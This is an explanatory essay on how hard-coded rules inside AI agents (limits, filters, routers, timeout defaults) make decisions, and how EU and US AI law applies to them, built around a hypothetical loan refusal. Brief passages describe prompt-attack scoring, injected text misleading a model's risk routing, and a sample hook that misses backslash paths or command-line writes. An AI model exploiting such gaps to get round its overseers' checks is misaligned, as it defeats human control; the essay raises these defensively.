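# Safety obligations and hard-coded decisions in AI agents

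## What do the hard-coded parts of an AI agent decide?

An AI agent is a software system in which a trained model plans steps and carries them out through tools, such as a database query or a payment order, with limited human involvement. Companies use agents to answer customers, process refunds, sift job applications and check loan documents. The model is only part of the software. Programmers also write ordinary code around it that sets spending limits, eligibility rules, filters and deadlines, and this code often determines what happens to the customer or applicant.

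European law has to deal with both the model and the hard-coded parts of an agent. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on those who supply or use "AI systems" and "general-purpose AI models", and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts some automated decisions about people. If a model reads a document and ten lines of hand-written code then refuse the loan, it is not obvious which of these rules apply to the refusal, or whether they leave part of it uncovered.

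### From a payslip to an executed action

The model is the trained component that turns an input into a prediction, a text or a proposed action. Scaffolding is all the software around the model, which feeds it inputs, checks its outputs and carries out actions. Developers often say "harness" for much the same thing. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a harness or scaffold as "the system that enables a model to act as an agent". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* draws a finer distinction between the two words, but also gives the developers' rule of thumb that everything in an agent except the model is the harness.

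A hypothetical lender uses an agent to handle loan applications. It refuses any loan if the applicant's monthly repayments exceed 40% of monthly income. When an application arrives with a payslip, the scaffolding sends the model the lender's instructions, the payslip and a description of each tool the model may call. These include an affordability check that takes two numbers, income and repayments. The model finds the income on the payslip and returns a structured request to run the check with an income of 2,400 and repayments of 960.

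The model's request has not yet had any effect on the applicant. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The scaffolding takes the two numbers out of the request, runs the check and sends the result back to the model in another message. The model may then request another tool, perhaps the one that issues the loan offer, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools or the code ends the loop. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, by engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, argues that the model can affect the outside world only through software that invokes tools for it, so controls belong there.

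This arrangement can make a decision hard for the model to explain. The model receives a tool's description and result, but never its code. If the model then writes the refusal letter, it may have only the word "refused" to work from, unless a programmer made the tool also return the reasons for the refusal.

The affordability check is a deterministic component, a part of the scaffolding that follows rules people wrote and always gives the same output for the same input. The model's outputs, by contrast, vary between runs. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) describe agents as combining a probabilistic model that proposes the next action with largely deterministic interfaces that execute it. By interfaces they mainly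 mean message formats, the standard form in which one program calls another. The deterministic part of commercial agents now includes much more than formats, including the business's own rules about who gets what.

A system can still give varying results when a fixed component follows a variable one. The same payslip, submitted twice, could yield two different incomes and so two different answers, even though the check always treats identical numbers the same way.

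### Workflows and agents

Developers commonly sort these systems by whether code or the AI model chooses the next step. In December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguished workflows, in which large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) and tools run along "predefined code paths", from agents, in which the LLM directs its own process and use of tools. LangChain, which makes software for building both, uses the same distinction in its documentation, as does Anthropic's later guide for businesses, *Building Effective AI Agents*. The lender's software is a workflow if it always reads the payslip, runs the check and sends a letter, in that order, and an agent in this narrower sense if the model can choose to open a bank statement first or ask for a missing page.

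For the applicant, though, the order of the steps may matter less than the deciding step, whose output determines what happens to the affected person or thing. Either can be hard-coded without the other. A model might read a dozen documents in any order it chooses, but the outcome could still depend on a 40% rule that it cannot change. It might also make the final yes-or-no decision itself within a rigid workflow.

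Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework describes a spectrum from "model decides everything" to "code decides everything". Developers choose for each step whether the model, code or a human should decide. Microsoft advises against using agents for highly structured tasks with strict rules, and says developers should write a function instead if they can. AWS is less keen on rigid workflows because it thinks they lose much of the benefit of using an LLM. It prefers to let the agent act freely within fixed permissions, but like Microsoft it puts hard limits in code.

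### Five places where code can be the deciding step

The simplest case is a threshold on a score. Some component, often a model, produces a number, and code compares it with a cut-off. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an example from the company's service for running agents. A safety check scores a request for signs of a "prompt attack", meaning text planted to hijack the model, and a rule permits or forbids the agent's next action according to the score. A lender could do the same with a predicted risk of default. The cut-off need not be part of the model that produces the score. Someone at the lender chooses it, and that choice decides the outcome for applicants whose scores are close to it.

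An eligibility rule tests facts about the person instead. In Oracle's AI Agent Studio, an LLM extracts the facts from a user's request, and the workflow passes them to a fixed function that returns a decision on, say, an entitlement or a fee. Oracle says the LLM "should not be the runtime decision-maker" for decisions of this kind. However, an LLM also writes the function from a policy document, before people test the code and publish it. The published function is deterministic, so if the LLM misunderstood the policy and the tests missed the error, the function will repeat it for every applicant to whom the misread rule applies.

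Oracle therefore tells its customers to test values just below, at and above each limit. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the sample code permits only amounts under 500, so a customer owed exactly $500 gets no refund. AWS also offers software that analyzes such rules mathematically to find any that permit everything, permit nothing or contradict one another, but these checks don't detect a limit that is slightly wrong.

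Filters act earlier, by stopping a file, a message or a tool from getting through. The lender's filter might discard attachments in the wrong format, so the applicant never reaches the affordability check. AWS's gateway, the checkpoint between an agent and its tools, removes any tools that the rules would always deny from the list the model receives. Filters tend to check the form of a thing, so they can miss the same thing in a different form. For example, Anthropic's documentation includes a sample hook, a piece of a developer's own code that runs at a set moment, such as just before an agent uses a tool. The hook blocks the agent from writing to a certain kind of configuration file. It misses the same file on a Windows computer, where file paths use backslashes instead of forward slashes, and it does not run at all if the model writes the file through the command line.

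Routers and timeout defaults also make decisions, but they are easy to overlook because they look like routine infrastructure. A router sorts incoming cases and sends them down different paths, such as one for refund requests and another for technical questions. If only some paths lead to a human reviewer, the router determines whether anyone looks at the case. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends that deterministic logic make the final routing decision, because malicious text in a request could cause a model to mark that request as low-risk.

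A timeout default decides what happens if the reviewer never answers. Agno, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers choose whether to approve the step's output, skip the step or cancel the whole workflow. The first sample in its documentation page *Timeout* approves a draft email after five minutes without a reply. The sample agent in Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* cancels the action, and AWS recommends a safe fallback, typically blocking. None of these outcomes depends on the merits of the case, because a programmer chose them in advance. There are also defaults for when the code itself fails, and they can differ with the kind of failure. If one of Anthropic's hooks takes too long to vet a tool call, the software blocks the call, but if the hook crashes, the call goes on to the ordinary permission procedure unless the developer has chosen the stricter setting.

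The last place where hard-coded decisions are made is the tool logic, which either executes the requested action or refuses it. AWS released its rules for this purpose to all customers in March 2026, and *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) stresses that they operate outside the agent's code. Security or compliance staff can write them without changing the agent, so people who didn't build the agent may set its limits. If no rule is in place, the gateway refuses every action. One of AWS's sample rule sets permits refunds below $500 and forbids any refund more than 90 days after the order.

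AWS also distinguishes the values a rule tests by where they come from. Some, such as a customer's tier, come from a trusted source, in this case a login token that the model cannot alter. Others, such as the quantity ordered, come from the model's own request. A rule can reject a quantity outside the permitted range, but it cannot check whether a quantity inside the range is correct.

### A loan refused at 40.9%

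The lender's applicant earns €2,400 a month and owes €960 a month in repayments. That is exactly 40% of income, which does not exceed the 40% limit, so the code accepts the loan. If the model misreads the payslip and reports an income of €2,350, the code calculates 40.9% and refuses the loan.

The applicant lost the loan because the model got the income slightly wrong and the repayments were close to the limit the lender had set. The error was €50, about 2%, and for most people it would have changed nothing. Among applicants who earn €2,400 and suffer the same misreading, only those with repayments above €940 and up to €960 lose a loan they should have had. With a limit of 41%, this applicant would have got the loan despite the error.

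The rule alone isn't to blame either. It did what its programmers intended with the numbers it received, and it would pass any test that used €2,350 and €960 as inputs, with a refusal as the correct result. Correcting the reading or moving the limit would have prevented the refusal, so neither part was enough to produce it alone. A team that tested the parts separately could easily find that the reader had a tolerable error rate and the rule had no errors, and ship both. Oracle's troubleshooting advice reflects this difficulty. When a result looks wrong, the first step is to inspect the values that went into the function, to see whether the fault lies in the extraction or in the rule.

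The lender is invented, but real agents do this kind of work. Anthropic describes agents made by Inscribe that check applicants' documents for fraud and verify the applicants' details for financial institutions, cutting a review from 30 minutes to 90 seconds.

Small changes to the lender's design shift the work between model, code and people. Four variants will serve for comparison.

| Variant | Where the figure comes from | What the code does | Human involvement |
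|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model reads the income from the payslip | Refuses if repayments exceed 40% of income | None |
| B | The model produces a risk score | Refuses if the score is on the wrong side of a cut-off | None |
| C | The applicant types in the income; there is no model | Refuses if repayments exceed 40% of income | None |
| D | The model reads the income from the payslip | Refuses if repayments exceed 40% of income | A clerk confirms each refusal |

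In variant A, anyone who doubts the refusal can compare the payslip with the figure of €2,350 and find the mistake. This check is not possible in variant B, because no document states the applicant's true risk score. The cut-off in variant B is as fixed as the 40% rule, but it tests the model's assessment of the applicant rather than a fact the model was supposed to copy.

Variant C is at the end of Microsoft's spectrum where code does everything. An applicant who mistypes the income as €2,350 gets the same 40.9% and the same refusal as in variant A, from the same line of code. Since the rule is identical, anyone who thinks that A calls for special duties and C does not must justify the difference by how the income reached the rule.

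With variant D, the clerk's ability to catch an error depends on what is on the screen. A clerk who sees only "40.9%, limit 40%" will confirm the refusal because the arithmetic is right, but one who has the payslip open might catch the error. AWS lists this among the common failures of human review, since review becomes a formality when reviewers see the proposed action without the data behind it. The clerk also sees only refusals, so if the model reads an income as too high and the code approves a loan the applicant cannot afford, nobody checks it.

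### What the AI Act and the GDPR each regulate

The AI Act is largely product-safety law. It mainly regulates AI systems, roughly machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, and it has separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable models on which most agents run. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent will typically contain such a model and count as an AI system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent built on another company's model therefore creates two regulated objects, for which different firms may be responsible. It also lists agents that assess creditworthiness among the Act's high-risk uses. Those uses carry the heaviest duties, which start to apply in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.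 The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data, whatever the technology, so it covers both the income that the applicant types in under variant C and the payslip that the model reads under variant A. Its Article 22 also limits decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement.

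## Which safety duties attach only to the model?

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models fall on the company that supplies the model. In the lender's case, that is the developer of the language model that reads the payslip, usually a different firm from the lender. The developer must document the model and, if it is among the most advanced, test it for large-scale dangers. The lender doesn't take on these duties by writing the 40% rule, and they don't make the developer answerable for that rule.

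### Which models count

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, or FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computation.

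The rule of thumb has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training compute was ten times the threshold. In variant A, the lender's payslip reader could be a general language model or a narrow one that just reads documents, and the model rules cover only the general one. The risk score in variant B probably comes from a narrow model that was trained on past loans and can only score risk. Nannini and colleagues note that the Act regulates only general-purpose models at the model level. The developer of a narrow scoring model therefore has no model duties, although the system around it may be heavily regulated.

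According to recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, "such as for example a user interface". The model duties still apply after that, whoever builds the agent. A model developer that sells the finished agent takes on any system duties as well.

Companies can have reasons to dispute where the boundary between model and system lies. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes Clearview AI, a US company whose facial recognition system used up to three billion images. When regulators objected on privacy grounds, Clearview replied that its algorithm was neutral and separate from its database of facial data. It continued to operate in most of the US but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. The paper attributes these outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case is weak evidence that the argument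 works.

### What a model provider must do

Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. They must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to firms that want to build the model into their own systems. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from these last two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. A lender that downloads such a model may therefore get less information about it than one that pays for a commercial service. Articles 53 to 55 don't require the lender to give the developer any information, including about its 40% rule.

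The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with serious effects that can spread widely. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, because it treats them as a way to manage the risk. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

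The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it considers that the model's autonomy or tool use may be decisive.

Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models.

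These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about Article 55.

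The Commission has already turned to the model rules after incidents involving agents. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman responded to incidents with OpenAI's agents in September by pointing to the power to restrict, withdraw or recall models. By November, according to a press report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred and how they had changed their safety practices. However, a recall would do little to fix a badly chosen limit. The lender would lose the model that reads its payslips, but it could then connect another model to the same 40% rule.

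### Tools and scaffolding in the Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, but more detailed guidance indicates that developers should assess what customers will attach to a model as well as the bare model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter on safety and security that sets out how providers of systemic-risk models can meet their duties. The Code is voluntary, and a provider may show compliance in another way. The chapter's recitals state that it concerns such providers "and not AI systems", but also that risk assessments should cover, as far as is foreseeable, the system architecture, other software around the model and the computing power available when it runs.

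Under the definition of "model" in the Code's glossary, one model can have many versions, including "versions with access to different tools". A developer that sells a model both as a plain chatbot and with command-line access can't assume that an assessment of the chatbot covers both. The Code lists the ability to use tools, access to them, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems among the possible sources of risk.

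The strongest provision concerns testing. Samwald and colleagues require "model elicitation", technical work to bring out everything a model can do, so that tests don't underestimate it. Developers must at least match the skills of likely misusers, and must also match the model's expected use, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Expected use includes the uses they plan for the model, as well as known uses of similar models unless they can rule out a similar use of their own. If customers will run a model as an agent that writes and executes code, a test in which it only answers questions is not enough.

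The tools and systems around a model also matter after release. Each developer that signs the Code gives the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reason to believe that this explanation no longer holds, for example because additional tools have materially changed what the model can do, or because others have materially changed how they build it into AI systems. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. A developer that runs its own agents must also monitor the model as part of those agents.

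Signatories must also keep records. They must be ready to give the AI Office a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems, explaining how software components "build or feed into each other", which comes close to describing scaffolding. After a serious incident, the Code of Practice by Samwald and colleagues requires a report on the chain of events and a root cause analysis that covers the model's inputs and any safeguards that failed.

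Some hand-written code comes directly under the model duties. The Code lists filters on a model's inputs and outputs among its examples of safety mitigations, and a filter can be a plain list of forbidden words. If the developer relies on such a filter to keep a risk acceptable, it must test whether the filter works, including when someone tries to get around it. The lender's 40% rule is therefore outside the model duties for reasons other than being separate from the model.

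### Why the lender's rule stays outside

One reason is that developers often don't know about the rule. The Code requires signatories to describe software components only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". Even a developer that hosts the model for the lender doesn't receive the affordability tool's code, and if the lender runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer may see nothing. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that agents widen the existing gaps in information between model providers, system providers and the businesses that use the systems. They also doubt that rules built around separate models or systems can deal with such risks.

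The kind of risk matters too. Samwald and colleagues name four systemic risks that every signatory must consider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to privacy and non-discrimination. If a leading model disadvantaged one ethnic group at hundreds of banks, its developer might have to treat that as a systemic risk. But the risk would have to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Misreading €2,400 as €2,350 would hardly qualify, since a much weaker model could make the same mistake.

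The duty to report incidents might cover slightly more. The Code gives signatories 15 days to report that their model led, even indirectly, to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A discriminatory loan refusal could be such a breach. But the 15 days start only when the developer learns of the model's involvement, and a rejected applicant has little reason to contact the developer of a model that the refusal letter may not mention.

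Even when the developer tests the model with realistic scaffolding, it does so to find out what the model can do in that setting. The developer doesn't have to check whether 40% is a sensible limit, or whether a programmer typed "at least" instead of the "more than" in the lender's policy. The lender may have to check these things under the separate duties for high-risk AI systems.

### One third of the training compute

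The lender could take on model duties if it changed the model enough. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

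For large language models of the usual kind, the guidelines estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Suppose the lender's model has 100 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens. The original training then took 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for the presumption of systemic risk. A third of that is 4 × 10²⁴. If the lender trains all the parameters further, P is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so the test simply compares the amounts of training data.

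| What the lender does | Training tokens added | Training compute added (FLOP) | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model further on a million loan files of 1,000 tokens each | 1 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | 0.005% |
| Trains the model further until it reaches the threshold | About 6.7 trillion | 4 × 10²⁴ | 33.3% |
| Adds the 40% rule | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Adds a tool that opens bank statements | 0 | 0 | 0% |

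The last two rows are zero because neither change involves training. For most models, the European Commission counts the computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For systemic-risk models, it also counts activities such as generating private training data, provided they enhance the model before deployment. The 40% rule runs after the model has returned its answer and doesn't change its parameters. Running the agent takes a lot of computation, but this isn't training either.

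A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A company that does no further training is below both thresholds.

The European Commission set a high threshold for treating a business that modifies a model as its provider. It expects a modification that meets the threshold to change the model in ways the original developer could not reasonably foresee, and it did not want every business that adapts a model to take on the developer's documentation duties. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Even then, their documentation need only cover the modification.

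A company that adds tools to a model probably does not become the model's provider, even if the tools greatly increase the model's capabilities. The European Commission treats adding software around a model as integrating it into a system, and a firm that does this may become the provider of the system. The one exception is when the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market and a firm sells a system containing the model there. That firm becomes the model's provider even if it has trained nothing. One could still argue that the one-third test is only an indicator, and that a company which greatly increases a model's capabilities by adding tools has met the underlying standard of significant change. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

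The duties that follow from adding a tool therefore depend on who adds it. If a developer that has signed the Code gives its model a powerful new tool, it may have to reassess the model before release. If the lender adds the same tool, the lender has no duty under the model rules. The developer may then have to update its report, but only if it learns of the change and the change undermines its case that the risks are acceptable.

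The one-third test also doesn't measure how much a new tool or setup improves the results. If better scaffolding let the same model complete twice as many tasks, the added training compute would still be zero.

### The American frontier laws

Three US states have passed laws on the most advanced AI, and these also base their duties on the model and its developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That total includes the computation the developer uses for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must address catastrophic risks, which involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,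 or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, originally defined the models it covered somewhat differently. It also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but added a minimum computing cost of $100 million. It included some cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate a larger one. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the version that takes effect in January 2027 requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

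Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and also regulates large frontier developers. It is the first state law to require these developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

Unlike the EU, these states set a test for the developer's revenue as well as for the model. A small laboratory that trains a very large model would therefore avoid California's heaviest duties, but the EU's systemic-risk duties would still apply if it sold the model in the EU. A bank with billions in revenue that has never developed a frontier model is outside all three state laws, even if it uses agents to refuse loans.

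## Is hand-written code part of an AI system under EU law?

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models don't cover the lender's 40% rule, but most of the Act concerns AI systems, which include more than the model. The duties for high-risk systems can apply to the 40% rule if it is part of an AI system, but probably not if it is ordinary software running alongside one. Whether it is part of the system depends on the one-sentence definition in Article 3(1) and on a recital that excludes some hand-written rules without making clear which ones.

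### The seven elements of Article 3(1)

The Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on the definition. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) appeared in final form in July 2025, after a draft in February. They are not binding. They divide the definition into seven elements, under which an AI system

1. is machine-based
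2. is designed to work with some degree of autonomy
3. may adapt after deployment
4. has objectives, whether or not anyone has stated them
5. "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs"
6. produces predictions, content, recommendations, decisions or similar outputs
7. can influence physical or virtual environments through those outputs.

Most of these elements don't prevent even the 40% rule from counting as AI. The rule runs on a computer, its programmers gave it an explicit goal, and it produces a decision with effects outside the software. It doesn't learn from the cases it handles, but the Act only says that an AI system "may" adapt.

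The European Commission sets a low bar for autonomy, so software that follows a rule people fixed in advance can still meet it. Software that takes hand-typed data and produces an output by itself is independent enough, as long as no human manually controls the output or specifies it exactly. People at the lender specified the rule that led to this applicant's refusal, but not the refusal itself. One of the Commission's examples is an expert system, which applies specialists' recorded knowledge to whatever a person types in and returns a recommendation.

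The remaining condition is inference, which the 40% rule meets in the everyday sense. From an income of €2,350, repayments of €960 and a limit of 40%, it concludes that the lender should refuse. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines inference as reasoning that derives conclusions from known premises, which can be facts or rules. The European Commission considers its own view compatible with that standard, but its view is stricter. It reads "infers how to" as mainly about how people built the system. They must have used an AI technique, either machine learning or a "logic- and knowledge-based" approach.

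### Recital 12 and the expert system

Under Recital 12, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", and the 40% rule seems to be a clear example. But the same recital includes logic- and knowledge-based approaches among the techniques that make something AI, and people write the rules in those approaches too. Data Protection Report, a blog by practising lawyers, called this a contradiction and complained that the Commission's draft had made it worse.

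Three paragraphs of the guidelines show the contradiction most clearly. In paragraph 39, the European Commission counts expert systems as AI. These systems draw conclusions from rules, facts and relationships that human experts have written down, using a deductive engine or operations such as "sorting, searching, matching, chaining". The Commission's example is early medical diagnosis software, which applied the knowledge of many doctors to a patient's symptoms.

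Paragraph 46 excludes "basic data processing", which is software that follows fixed human-programmed rules without any learning, reasoning or modelling. Its examples include ordinary spreadsheets and a database that sorts or filters customers by what they bought last month, so sorting appears in both the included and excluded categories.

Paragraph 48 excludes classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer when an exact one would take too long. The European Commission's example is a chess program that uses minimax, which chooses each move by assuming the opponent will always make the best reply. The Commission notes that the program can assess positions without having learned from data, but the diagnostic software in paragraph 39 didn't learn from data either. Later in the guidelines, the Commission refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems"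 without explaining how they differ from expert systems that are AI.

The lender's rule could fall under either paragraph 39 or paragraph 46, depending on how a programmer writes it. The programmer could write it as a single instruction that divides repayments by income and refuses the loan if the result is more than 40%. This is a fixed rule applied to two numbers, as in paragraph 46.

Alternatively, the lender's credit experts could put their policy into a rules engine, a general program that applies whatever rules people load into it. One rule classes applicants as overcommitted if repayments exceed 40% of income, and another refuses overcommitted applicants. When an applicant's figures match the first rule, the engine records that the applicant is overcommitted, then finds and applies the second rule. The engine thus applies experts' rules by matching and chaining, as in paragraph 39.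 Both programs give the same answer to every applicant.

Probably the best way to reconcile the paragraphs is to ask how much of the path from input to answer the software determines. If programmers wrote out every path, the software is carrying out instructions. If experts wrote a thousand separate rules and the engine determines which ones apply to a case, and in what order, it can reach conclusions that nobody wrote down for that case, which is closer to reasoning. On this test, the lender's two-rule engine is still basic data processing, while a welfare agency's engine with a thousand interacting rules may be an AI system.

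But the chess program doesn't fit this test, because it also finds moves that its programmers never wrote down. Data Protection Report suggested a similar distinction, between basic and complex rules, but questioned why the Commission had excluded such a sophisticated program. The Commission says that whether a system counts as an AI system can't be determined automatically and depends on that system's architecture and functionality.

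### Rules that an LLM wrote

Recital 12 refers to rules defined "solely" by people, which creates a newer problem when an LLM writes the eligibility function, as in Oracle's product. People approve the rule but are not the only ones to define it. The European Commission also says that basic data processing involves no learning, reasoning or modelling "at any stage of the system lifecycle", and it counts building a system as part of that lifecycle.

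A lender with such a function would have to argue that the LLM was merely a tool for writing the software, like a text editor. This argument is reasonable, because rejecting it would make an invoicing program an AI system if its developer had used a coding assistant, but not if the developer had typed the same code by hand.

The argument is weaker if the lender used machine learning on past loans to find that 40% was the most profitable limit. The code would be the same single line, but the number in it would come from data. An inspector who saw only the code could not tell how the number was chosen.

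### Credit scores and long-established methods

For lenders, the more valuable exclusion may be one for old statistical methods. Variant B refuses applicants according to a risk score, and a common way to calculate such scores is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Here p is the estimated probability of default, each x is a fact about the applicant, such as income or years in a job, and each b is a weight. People usually choose which facts to include, but a computer calculates the weights from past loans. The formula is therefore not a rule that people alone defined.

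Even so, paragraph 42 of the European Commission's guidelines excludes from the definition of an AI system those systems that improve mathematical optimisation or that speed up and approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". Data Protection Report thought this could be "hugely impactful" because it might free many credit-scoring and insurance systems from the high-risk duties, but warned that regulators and courts might not follow the guidelines.

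In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, argues that logistic regression is still AI when it helps to make decisions about people. The ICCL relies on paragraph 45 of the guidelines, where the Commission contrasts adjustments that make a system run more efficiently with adjustments to its decision-making model. The ICCL seems to have the better reading, since the Commission's examples are weather simulations and the allocation of satellite bandwidth, and neither involves scoring a person. But paragraph 42 is worded loosely enough that a bank could still argue that the logistic regression it uses to score people is not AI.

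The ICCL also objects to the Commission's reasons. According to recital 12, AI goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling", and the ICCL takes any one of the three to be enough. The Commission accepts that the excluded methods can infer but says they remain basic data processing, and it treats their long-established use as a sign of this. The ICCL calls that reasoning bizarre because it thinks a method's age should make no difference. Data Protection Report suggests a possible explanation, that the Act was meant for new technologies whose risks people don't yet fully understand. Article 3(1) doesn't mention age, although limiting the Act to new technologies may be good policy.

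In paragraph 49, the European Commission excludes "simple prediction systems" from the definition of an AI system. These are systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could achieve, even if they technically use machine learning. One example is a forecast that always predicts the historical average price. Taken literally, this would also exclude a large neural network that predicted defaults no better than a simple average. Both critics were writing about the February draft, but the passages they criticized are still in the July version.

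### The case for leaving ordinary software out

The European Commission has an argument for excluding some software from the definition of an AI system. Almost every program turns inputs into outputs, so a definition that didn't require inference would cover nearly all software. The Commission says AI systems can handle complex relationships in data and produce more nuanced outputs than other software. It also stresses that the Act is meant for the most significant risks, and that the vast majority of AI systems will have no duties under it.

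A model's complexity is a good reason for some special duties. Anyone at the lender can read the 40% rule and work out what it will do to an applicant with a given income, which is impossible with a model that has billions of parameters. But a rule that is easy to read can still be wrong, and it will then be wrong for everyone in the same position.

The point about risk is a less convincing reason for a narrow definition. The Act's duties depend mostly on what a system is for, so a wider definition would add few duties for the owner of a warehouse spreadsheet. It would add the most in areas such as credit, where fixed rules make decisions that matter to people and the Act is strictest about the systems it already covers.

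For anything beyond plainly ordinary software, Data Protection Report advises companies to ask first whether the use is prohibited or high-risk, and only then whether the tool might not count as AI. It suggests that the second question may not be worth the effort for prohibited uses, where fines reach 7% of worldwide turnover.

### Three readings of a mixed system

Variant A contains both kinds of software. The payslip reader is almost certainly AI, since the European Commission uses language models as an example of systems that learn from data. The 40% rule is probably not AI by itself. The guidelines have no general test for software that combines the two, and the Act can be read in at least three ways.

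Under a whole-system reading, variant A is one AI system and the 40% rule is part of it. This reading fits the wording best. Article 3(1) requires the system as a whole to infer, not each component. Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules defined only by people, so it does not exclude an agent that contains a trained model. The European Commission counts ordinary code, applications and even operating systems as software that can be part of an AI system. Under Recital 97, adding a user interface can turn a model into a system, even though the interface infers nothing. Data Protection Report likewise predicts that a system combining an excluded method with other techniques will usually count as AI.

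The European Commission's account of outputs gives this reading some further support. A recruitment system that suggests a candidate for people to consider produces a recommendation. The Commission says in paragraph 57 that recommendations become decisions if they are "automatically applied", and in paragraph 58 it describes a decision as the result of a fully automated process. In variant B, the model produces only a score, and hand-written code turns the score into a refusal. If the refusal is the AI system's decision, the system must include that code. The passages give less support in variant A, because an income figure is not a recommendation about a loan. In variant D, the refusal remains a recommendation if the clerk actually evaluates it.

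On the whole-system reading, it is hard to know where the system stops. The lender's refusal may also pass through software that prints letters and updates accounts, and it would be odd to call all of this one AI system. The European Commission speaks of components that "enable the AI system to function", but the payslip reader functions without the 40% rule. A sensible limit would be to include only the components that the system needs to do its job. Deciding on loans requires both the payslip reader and the rule, but not the software that prints letters.

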